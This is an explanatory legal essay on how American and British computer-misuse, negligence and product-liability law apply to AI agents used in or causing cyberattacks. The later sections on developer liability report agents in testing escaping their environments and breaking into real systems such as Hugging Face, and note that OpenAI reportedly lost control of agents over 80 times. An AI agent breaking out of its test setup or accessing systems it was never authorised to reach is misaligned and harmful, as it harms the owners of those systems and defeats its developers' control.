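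When access is vetted, an established security company can probably show why it needs a model that will help with hacking, but an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software may find this harder. They need to find flaws before criminals do, and if a model refuses to help them, the people who use the software are less safe.

Governments could go further and restrict the release of open-weight models, but this would also disadvantage honest users. AISI points out that organisations can run these models without sending data to an AI company, and can rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research requires access to the weights. A ban on new releases would deprive a hospital, for example, of better models that it could run privately, and it would not remove the models that criminals had already downloaded.

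## Computer-misuse law when a person directs the AI

Identity checks can make an attack harder to start, but after an attack, prosecutors and victims mostly rely on computer-misuse laws. The main American and British statutes date from 1984 and 1990, long before anyone could instruct an AI in ordinary English to break into a company's computers. They still fit that case well because guilt depends on what a person did to a computer and what they intended or knew, regardless of the tools they used.

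### What American law punishes

Congress has amended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) many times. Its text in govinfo's *Title 18 § 1030* contains seven offences, four of which matter most for attacks that use AI.

Paragraph (a)(2) is the best fit for an ordinary break-in. To convict someone, prosecutors have to prove that the person:

- accessed a computer
- did so intentionally
- had no authorisation, or went beyond it
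- obtained information from a "protected computer" by doing so

Almost any machine on the internet is a protected computer, because the term covers computers used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, including some outside the United States. A first offence carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

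Paragraph (a)(5) concerns damage, which means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An intruder who copies a file and leaves everything working has probably done no damage in this sense, however valuable the file was. The paragraph has three grades, which differ mainly in the person's state of mind.

| Grade | Required mental state | Required result | Maximum for a first offence |
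|---|---|---|---|
| **(a)(5)(A)** | Knowingly sends a program or command, intending damage | Damage | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 |
| **(a)(5)(B)** | Intends the unauthorised access and is reckless about damage | Damage | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 |
| **(a)(5)(C)** | Intends the unauthorised access | Damage and financial loss | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, interference with someone's medical care, and damage to ten or more computers. A person who commits the first grade of the offense and knowingly or recklessly causes a death can go to prison for life.

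Paragraph (a)(6) makes it a crime to trade in passwords or similar information with intent to defraud, which could apply to people who resell stolen keys to AI accounts. Paragraph (a)(7) covers extortion, such as threatening to damage a company's computers or publish its stolen data unless it pays. The threat is a crime even if the extortionist never broke in. The Act also punishes attempts and conspiracies, so police who learn of a plan don't have to wait for it to succeed.

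### Gates up or gates down

Authorisation has caused the most argument. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Georgia police sergeant who had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors said he had exceeded his authorised access.

The Court disagreed. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the Court limited this part of the Act to people who obtain information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. The sergeant was entitled to use the database, so his bad reason for using it didn't make the search a computer crime. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett calling this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning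 that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular part of it.

The law professor Orin Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, welcomed the decision as a major victory for a narrow reading of the Act. He noted that the Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close a gate, or whether a contract or written policy can too.

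Using an agent doesn't change which files a person is authorized to access. Suppose an employee who plans to sell customer files tells an agent to collect them. If the employee can already open those files for work, the access is authorized and the CFAA probably doesn't apply, although laws on trade secrets might. If the agent instead uses a colleague's stolen password to reach the payroll files, the access is unauthorized.

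### The British Act and the Budapest Convention

Section 1 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function intending to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Unlike (a)(2), it doesn't require the person to obtain anything, or even to get in. Someone who starts an agent on their own laptop with this intention has probably committed the offence before the agent reaches its target.

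| What the person does | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks in to get data** | (a)(2): up to 1 year, or 5 in more serious cases | Section 1: up to 2 years |
| **Damages or disrupts a system** | (a)(5): up to 10 years in most cases | Section 3: up to 10 years, for intention or recklessness |
| **Causes a death or a national emergency** | (a)(5)(A): up to life if someone dies | Section 3ZA: up to 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
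| **Supplies passwords or hacking tools** | (a)(6): up to 1 year, for passwords only | Section 3A: up to 2 years, for both |
| **Demands money with threats** | (a)(7): up to 5 years | Ordinary blackmail law: up to 14 years |

Section 3ZA applies to unauthorised acts that cause serious damage to human welfare, the environment, an economy or national security, or create a significant risk of such damage. The person must know that the act is unauthorised, and must intend the serious damage or be reckless about it. A criminal who released AI agents onto a hospital's network could be guilty even if no patient was harmed, provided the risk was significant and the criminal disregarded it.

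Section 3A covers preparation. A person commits an offence by making or obtaining a program in order to use it for computer misuse, or by supplying one believing that somebody is likely to use it that way. The software that the attackers built around exploit_agent would be an obvious example. If police found it before anyone used it in an attack, they could already charge its maker under this section.

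Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to have laws of this kind. It covers programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, as well as passwords and access codes, when somebody makes, sells or obtains them for that purpose. It exempts authorised testing. A general-purpose language model isn't designed primarily for crime, but an attack program built on top of one may be. Countries can opt out of much of Article 6, but not the ban on selling or distributing passwords for crime. This helps explain how the United States, also a member, can have a computer-misuse act with an offence for trading passwords but no general one for supplying tools.

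### One instruction and 4,000 steps

Suppose a former employee of Northgate, a fictional haulage company, types one sentence telling an AI agent to break into the company's network and copy its customer list, then goes to bed. Overnight, the agent takes 4,000 steps to scan the company's website, find an unpatched flaw, get into the network and download the list.

All the elements of (a)(2) are present. Somebody entered Northgate's computers and obtained information from them. The entry was unauthorized, because the company had cancelled the former employee's login and had never permitted anyone to enter through the flaw. The former employee intended the entry and knew that Northgate hadn't agreed to it. An agent made the entry, but another federal statute treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had done it themselves.

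The agent's autonomy makes no difference to whether there was a crime, because the former employee intended the access from the start. The result would be the same if the former employee had typed all 4,000 commands by hand or approved them one at a time. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), federal prosecutors must be prepared to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. An agent may make this easier to prove, because a jury can understand "break into Northgate and copy the customer list" much more readily than a page of code, and the AI company may have kept a record of the instruction.

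Autonomy can still affect how serious the crime is. Suppose the agent also deletes Northgate's backups to hide what it did, and the company spends $200,000 restoring them. If the former employee wanted this, it falls under the first grade of (a)(5), with a maximum sentence of ten years. If they knew the agent tended to destroy things and ran it anyway, it is probably the second grade, with a maximum of five years. If the possibility never occurred to them, it is the third grade, with a maximum of one year. The more an agent decides for itself, the more often a court will have to work out which parts of the damage its operator intended or foresaw.

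### When the target changes

Suppose the former employee instead tells the agent to find any business with weak security and steal its customer data. British law covers this directly, because under section 1 the intention needn't be directed at any particular computer, program or data. The American Act refers only to accessing "a computer", so a person who wants the agent to break in somewhere seems to have the required intention whichever computer it accesses.

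An early case supports this reading. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that in 1988 Robert Morris released a self-copying program that took down portions of the early internet, and was found guilty under the CFAA. Morris hadn't picked the individual machines or meant to crash them. The appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the access, and the version of the Act then in force didn't require him to intend the damage. His worm couldn't make new plans, but it selected its next targets without his input.

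The law is harder to apply when the agent enters a system its operator never had in mind. For example, the agent might find Northgate well defended and break into its payroll provider to look for a way in from there. If the former employee had told the agent to go through Northgate's suppliers, they intended that access too. If they had only said "use any route you like", a prosecutor could argue that this included the payroll provider, and the defence could reply that the former employee had never thought about it.

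The reply has some force because recklessness about damage is enough for the second grade of (a)(5), but the Act contains no offence of reckless access. A person who knows that an agent might stray into other networks, and doesn't care, has knowingly accepted a harm without clearly intending the access. Human-directed misuse is therefore slightly broader than the crime. A court might partly reduce this difference by treating an outcome the person knew was practically certain as intended.

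Either way, the former employee is still guilty of attempting to break into Northgate. The payroll company could also sue. The CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" claim compensation, and the company could argue that its loss resulted from the attempt on Northgate. Liability is harder to establish when the operator never wanted a break-in anywhere, as at OpenAI, because there is no intended crime to base it on.

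### Which person does the accessing

In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered who is acting when an AI agent visits a website, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026). Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a customer's behalf. The Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about what to do next.

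Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site. Perplexity didn't, and chose not to send a signal that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law. In March a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon until the court decided the case. On 4 August three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, unanimously overturned the injunction.

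Judge Milan Smith began with the word "whoever", which introduces the offences in the CFAA and refers to people and organisations. The Assistant is therefore "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so under the CFAA it can't access a computer itself. On the evidence so far, the judges thought that the customer, not Perplexity, had used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the customer's computer, but they never communicated directly with Amazon's.

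Amazon argued partly from the Assistant's autonomy, saying that an ordinary browser displays pages while the Assistant navigates the site on its own under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Perplexity replied that software has no intention apart from what its user tells it to do. The judges didn't think the Assistant's abilities were enough to make Perplexity the one accessing Amazon. They also worried that if Perplexity had committed a crime, its customers might be guilty of helping, and they doubted that Congress wanted to expose people to prosecution for shopping this way. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, the judges had to resolve any real ambiguity against liability.

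Under this reasoning, someone like the former employee could hardly blame the agent. They are in the same position as Perplexity's customer, except that they know the computer's owner hasn't given them permission. But the ruling settles only that a person accesses the computer, and Techdirt says the challenging part is figuring out which person.

Smith limited the decision to the facts before the court and left open whether a company with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a site. The judges didn't decide whether anybody had authorisation, or whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, such as tort law. They also didn't overrule their 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. In that case the court had assumed that the company was accessing Facebook.

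Eric Goldman, a law professor, compares Perplexity with RMG in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. RMG's software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG also relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid being blocked. Ticketmaster won its case against RMG. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users, and thinks that a provider that does too much will become the legally relevant actor, though the threshold is not yet known.

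Uncertainty about who accessed the victim's computers matters less for deliberate crimes. Suppose a criminal service runs hacking agents on its own servers, and a customer types in the name of a company. Unlike Perplexity's servers, the service's servers contact the victim directly, so both seller and customer could be accessing the victim's computers. If they both want the break-in, prosecutors can charge them with conspiracy without deciding which of them accessed the computers. The question matters more when one of them is innocent. For example, if an honest AI company sells a general-purpose agent to a thief, the Ninth Circuit's approach suggests that the thief is the one accessing the computers.

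### Honest testers and the planned British reform

Security testers do many of the same things as criminals, but they commit no offence if they have the owner's permission. Researchers who look for flaws in other people's systems without permission are in a weaker position in Britain, because the Computer Misuse Act has no public-interest defence. In February 2026 the opposition proposed an amendment to a separate bill that would have made the government review whether such a defence was needed, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records.

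In May the government announced that a National Security Bill would update the Act. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports that the bill will give police new search powers and create a Cyber Crime Risk Order, which would impose controls on the behaviour of cyber criminals. The campaign group CyberUp has since said it still expects reform through this bill.

The government has also promised a defence for researchers, but The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the plans, that it would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by one professional body would qualify. About 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry currently hold that accreditation.

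Accredited researchers would also have to carry out the tests personally. The plans don't address whether using an agent to scan a system counts as testing it personally. If it doesn't, the number of steps an agent takes alone would matter greatly to honest researchers, who could lose the defence by using one, but not to criminals. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal, so it may change.

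### The law in use

A victim can sue under the CFAA without waiting for prosecutors. Microsoft sued over Storm-2139's sale of access to AI models through stolen keys, filing in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, five months after it discovered the thefts. A victim usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss in a year, which can include the cost of investigating, and can then ask for compensation and court orders.

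The court orders were the more useful part. One let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, which disrupted the group before anyone had to appear in court. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam who it believed had developed the tools. It also said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

The authorisation question in this case was simple, because Microsoft had issued the keys to its customers, not to the thieves. But the harm that attracted the most attention was the sexual images of celebrities. The CFAA was relevant to those images only because the group had reached the models through stolen accounts. Someone who made the same images with an open-weight model on their own computer would not have accessed anyone else's computer.

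Some of the early criminal cases come from Japan. According to press reports, a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended prison sentence in October 2024 for creating ransomware with the help of AI chatbots. He was convicted of making the program, which is the sort of preparation that Article 6 is meant to cover. In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of breaking into the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a phone company. The boys had reportedly used ChatGPT to improve their program and sold phone lines obtained in other people's names.

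Both cases involved AI that helped people write code, so there was no serious doubt about who was acting. They show that ordinary computer-crime law can deal with AI assistance, but neither shows how a court would treat an operator who gave an AI one instruction and slept while it carried out the attack. The statutes and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning both suggest that such an operator would be just as guilty.

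### Harms outside these laws

Some of the most costly misuse of AI involves no unauthorised access. The employees in the alleged Manhattan frauds, like the employee at Arup, were authorised to use their companies' payment systems. The criminals deceived people rather than breaking into computers. Prosecutors can instead use fraud laws, and the American offence of wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, far more than a basic computer break-in. The Take It Down Act, a federal law of 2025, makes it a crime to publish fake sexual images without the consent of the person shown.

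Computer-misuse law is harder to apply to state surveillance, because an intelligence service that collects records from its own country's phone networks may have the networks' permission or a legal power to demand access. The CFAA also exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work by American agencies. Privacy law and the requirement for a court order are supposed to restrain such services, but in Mali the people responsible for enforcing that requirement work for the same state that commissioned the Lakana 360 platform.

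Even when a statute clearly applies, someone has to identify the attacker and bring them to court. Google found the exploit_agent server but hasn't publicly named its operator. If the operator is a Russian citizen living in Russia, Russia's constitution would forbid extradition. Attackers who work for a government have even less to fear from its police. The law is a more serious threat to people who, like the former employee, live in the same country as their victim and have an obvious motive.

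Investigations are also slower than agents. The theft of login tokens in the ShinyHunters case took about 34 hours. In the Manhattan case, prosecutors announced charges nine months after the alleged frauds ended and more than two years after they began. The prospect of prison may deter some people from starting, but once an agent is inside a network, only the victim's defences or the company supplying the model can act quickly enough to limit what it steals.

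## Legal responsibility when no one intended the break-in, and for suppliers

Suppose an AI developer is testing an agent on a practice server. The agent finds a way onto the internet and breaks into Northgate, the fictional haulage company, because some of its files might help with the test. It takes the same 4,000 steps as the former employee's agent and copies the same customer list. Northgate suffers the same loss, but nobody intended the break-in, and it isn't clear that anybody has committed a crime.

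Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* AI agents are now testing that assumption, and Congress may need to act. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, illustrated the difficulty at a Senate hearing when he said that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", according to Johnson's survey of legal opinion for CyberScoop.

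Ohm is right about the conduct, but replacing the AI agent with an employee also adds a guilty mind. A company can be guilty of a crime because courts attribute to it what its employees did and intended in the course of their work. An AI agent isn't a person under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), as the Ninth Circuit held in the Perplexity case, so it has no guilty mind for a court to attribute to anyone, and prosecutors have to show that a human had the required mental state.

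### What the developer knew, and when

Criminal law distinguishes several mental states. People intend a result if they want it, and courts sometimes treat them as also intending results they know are practically certain. They are reckless if they see a serious risk and take it without good reason, and negligent if they should have seen the risk but didn't. The table applies these mental states to a developer whose agent breaks into a stranger's computers during a test.

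| Mental state | Before a first incident | After a first incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Intention** | No evidence of it | Still no evidence of it |
| **Knowledge** | Very hard to show | Arguable if the developer repeats the same test |
| **Recklessness** | Possible if staff ignored warnings | Much easier to show |
| **Negligence** | Arguable | Easier still |

Intention is the least promising basis for holding the companies legally responsible. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to break in. An earlier incident doesn't change that, because knowing that a system might break in isn't the same as intending it to. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't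 consider a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act charge under the present law.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagrees. He thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do, and that later incidents are at least "knowing". Anthropic's figures partly support his argument. Its models broke into real systems in six of 141,006 test runs. If the company repeated all those runs under the same conditions, and each had the same independent chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one would be about 99.8% (1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁴¹⁰⁰⁶). But the chance in any particular run would be only about 0.004%, so the company could truthfully say that it expected each run to be harmless.

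Courts have generally been reluctant to treat statistical knowledge of this kind as knowledge of a particular crime. A firm that builds skyscrapers may be almost sure that a worker will eventually die on one of its sites, but few people would say it knowingly kills that worker. Prosecutors would also have to show what a company knew when it ran the test. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old tests after OpenAI's disclosure, so it may have had no such warning when it ran them.

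A developer can't escape responsibility by deliberately avoiding the facts. Courts can treat people as knowing something if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that turned off its monitoring to avoid learning what its agents were doing might well be treated this way. A company whose staff misread an alarm, as OpenAI's seem to have done in June, probably wouldn't be.

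Recklessness is easier to show than intent. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its AI agents recklessly.

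However, the CFAA would be of limited use for this, because even its offence of reckless damage requires an intended break-in. The British Act has a similar gap, because its section 3 covers reckless damage only by someone who knows that their act is unauthorised.

The developer and the former employee ran the same agent, which did the same things to the same company. The law can easily hold the former employee responsible, however much the agent did alone, because the one-sentence instruction shows intent to break in. Holding the developer responsible is very hard because the agent chose the target. Hacking statutes therefore work best in cases that fit the intentions-only claim, and worst where the system's autonomy contributed most to the harm.

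This gap may be justified. Most people think causing an accident is less wicked than committing a burglary, and a law that ignored the difference could send an engineer to prison for a badly configured server. Bailey also doubts that amending the CFAA would help, since such laws are supposed to apply the same way whatever the technology. But Northgate still has to pay for the break-in unless some other law makes the developer pay.

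### Negligence, products and tigers

A civil court can order compensation without finding that anyone intended harm. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, lawsuits over rogue agents would most likely claim negligence. Northgate would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused its loss.

Judge Learned Hand suggested a well-known test for reasonable precautions in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a developer plans 141,006 test runs, knows that agents have been breaking into real systems at Anthropic's rate, and expects each break-in to cost the victim $200,000. It should expect six break-ins and $1.2 million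 in losses. If checking that the test environment has no internet connection would prevent them, the developer should be willing to spend up to $1.2 million on the check, which would cost far less.

Before the first incident, the developer could argue that P had seemed close to zero. Each new incident makes this harder to believe. The developer might still say that nobody could have predicted exactly how the agent got out. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a legal article about agents that injure people, argues that courts shouldn't excuse a developer just because the route to the harm was new or complicated. This seems right for hacking tests too. Finding routes that people have missed is part of being good at hacking, so a developer who expects a model to hack well should also expect it to find some routes that nobody predicted.

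Negligence claims have other weaknesses. American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, so a company whose files an agent copied may find it harder to recover money than one whose machines it damaged. A victim may also struggle to prove what happened inside the developer's test environment, because the developer holds most of the records.

Under product liability law, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would settle this by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's Senate office. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposes the bill,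 arguing that it would set back American AI and the economy. Product liability would in any case be a poor fit for escapes during testing, because it mainly concerns things a company has put on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models.

Nelson's tiger suggests a stricter rule. In most American states, a tiger's owner is liable for injuries it causes even if the cage was locked, because keeping a tiger is dangerous however careful the owner is. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm wants this kind of strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. This would give companies a reason to take precautions that a court might never think of requiring. But the rule wouldn't have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody.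 Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants changes that would also make companies liable for catastrophic risks. Ordinary compensation does little to deter such risks, because a company can't pay more than it has, and lawsuits might not be possible after a large enough catastrophe.

### California's law and two lawsuits

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the claim, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

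A lawsuit filed in September may test how much this helps. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law. That law applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. Because the law covers causing access, LASST could avoid an argument about whether OpenAI or its agents accessed the computers, and AB 316 should stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy.

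Neither solves the problem of the word "knowingly". AB 316 rules out the argument that the AI did it, but not the argument that the defendant didn't know it would. OpenAI may also dispute whether AB 316 applies, because it refers to harm to the plaintiff and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems rather than LASST's. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a broader approach when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two civil statutes:

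- section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, part of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices
- section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares

Neither requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted a break-in. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled and monitored its tests. This allegation depends on whether OpenAI's statements were true, so it could succeed even if nobody could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face.

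According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. Their dates could be important, because incidents from before July would be evidence that OpenAI had been warned, and later ones that it hadn't fixed the problem.

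*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the suit seems to single the company out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This is a reasonable complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't help OpenAI much in court, because a danger the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

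California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a violation by each for every customer OpenAI had misled, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to repay improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it runs its tests. An order to change the tests could do more than a fine to prevent another break-in.

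State officials are well placed to bring this sort of case. Wilf-Townsend, a Georgetown law professor quoted by MLex (2026), says consumer-protection laws give the most flexibility to state attorneys general, who needn't tie their claims to a particular consumer. Ohm thinks the Federal Trade Commission could similarly use its own ban on unfair and deceptive practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

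### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act to address the gap in the CFAA. It would create criminal and civil liability for both operators and developers. According to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking, and a developer would be liable for failing to use reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do.

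The test for developers concerns what they know about the system rather than whether they intended the break-in. After the incidents of 2026, every leading developer has reason to know that its models can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. That is close to the civil standard of negligence, and it would be unusual to imprison people for failing to meet it. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, states that Murphy has said executives could go to jail, and that state attorneys general could bring cases as well as the federal government.

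The test for operators is also unclear about whose recklessness counts. "Recklessly" normally describes a person's state of mind, and the law does not recognise an agent as having one. If the word refers to the operator, the bill would cover someone who let an agent run all weekend after seeing it attack other systems. If it refers to the agent, a court would have to decide what makes software reckless, and an operator who took every sensible precaution might still be guilty.

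Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had. In a news release the same day, carried by Targeted News Service, Hawley said only that they had announced it, and LaCasse wrote the next day that they planned to introduce it. The bill also faces opposition. Roll Call describes Hawley as at odds with the White House and much of his party, and other Republicans at his hearing stressed the need to keep up with China.

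### When a customer does the harm

If the former employee attacks Northgate with an agent from an honest AI company, running on a server rented from an honest cloud provider, the former employee is guilty. The two companies aren't accomplices just because the attack used what they sold. Federal law punishes people who aid a crime as if they had committed it, but only if they did something to help and intended the crime to succeed, which suppliers can't do if they don't know about it.

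In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court considered when suppliers are liable to their customers' victims. After a gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the Islamic State, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law, alleging that the companies had knowingly let the group use their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. The companies knew in general that the group used their services, but they treated it like any other user and had no real connection with the attack.

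An AI company with a million customers may be sure that about 100 of them are attackers, but if it doesn't know which ones, it is in much the same position as Twitter. The argument from statistics fails here because being sure that somebody will commit a crime isn't the same as taking part in it. For the same reason, the argument is weak against a developer whose agents break out.

*Cox v. Sony* (2026) went further, holding that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use its service that way. A plaintiff can show this intent by proving that the provider encouraged the infringement or designed its service for it. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices that people were using their connections to copy music illegally, and a jury had awarded $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled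 for Cox because continuing to serve a customer known to be infringing isn't enough to show intent.

*Cox* was about copyright and *Taamneh* was about a terrorism statute, so neither directly settles a hacking case, but together they suggest how courts would treat different suppliers.

| Supplier | What it knows | Is it likely to be an accomplice? |
|---|---|---|
| **AI company with an undetected attacker among its customers** | Some customers misuse the model | No |
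| **Cloud provider that rents the attacker a server** | Who is paying, but usually not what they are doing | No |
| **Developer of an open-weight model** | Strangers will download it, and some will misuse it | No, unless it designed or promoted the model for crime |
| **AI company that the victim has warned about a particular account** | This customer is attacking this victim | Uncertain |
| **Seller of stolen keys and ways round safeguards** | Customers come for forbidden uses | Very probably, and guilty of its own offences too |

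The warned company is the hardest case. It could cite *Cox*, but when people keep helping with a crime they fully understand, criminal courts sometimes infer that they intend it to succeed. The harm from a copied song is also easier to repair than the damage from an agent's ongoing attack on a hospital network.

Britain's offence of supplying hacking tools looks broader. Read literally, it might cover a company that releases an open-weight model believing that some users will hack with it. But under official guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the article is sold through legitimate channels and widely used for legitimate purposes. A general-purpose model would easily meet both criteria.

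The head of the FBI, Kash Patel, takes a similarly narrow view. At a congressional hearing in September, he said that the authorities can't punish people who made something lawfully if "a criminal took it and changed it". That view would protect developers of open-weight models even if someone could remove a model's safeguards in a few minutes.

### Whether suppliers should owe more

Suppliers can often prevent harm more easily than anyone else. An AI company can read a suspicious customer's requests and close the account within minutes, whereas Northgate may not know that anyone is attacking it. The victim is also unlikely to recover money from an anonymous attacker abroad. If the supplier isn't liable, it keeps the attacker's fees while victims pay for the damage. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for an exemption from liability and that he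 opposed it.

The main argument against a wider duty is that it would make suppliers too cautious. Suppose, as before, that a company's monitoring flags 90 attackers and 9,999 honest customers. Each attacker would do $800,000 of damage. The company makes $100 from each customer. Investigating a flagged customer would cost it $500 and reliably show whether they were an attacker. A banned honest customer would lose $1,000 of value.

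| What the company does | Cost to the company if it isn't liable | Cost to the company if it is liable for all damage | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the flags** | $0 | $72 million | $72 million |
| **Bans everyone it flagged** | $1 million | $1 million | $11 million |
| **Investigates, then bans the attackers** | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |

Without liability, the company's cheapest choice is to ignore the flags, and victims lose $72 million. With full liability, it bans everyone, which is much better for victims but harms almost 10,000 honest people, perhaps including the volunteer who maintains free software. Investigating would be best overall, but the company wouldn't choose it under either rule because the company doesn't bear the honest customers' losses.

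This suggests that a duty to take reasonable care would be better than either no duty or full liability. A law could require suppliers to investigate serious warnings, and to act quickly when a victim identifies an account, without making them pay for every crime their customers commit. But this conclusion depends on invented figures. If investigating cost $2,000 per customer, the total would be about $20 million, and banning everyone would be cheaper overall. Investigating also means reading more of what honest customers write, a drawback the table doesn't include.

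Know-your-customer rules impose a limited duty of this kind on cloud providers. A similar duty would not work for the developer of an open-weight model, who has no account to close. To make that developer responsible, lawmakers would have to regulate the release itself, before anyone had committed a crime with the model.
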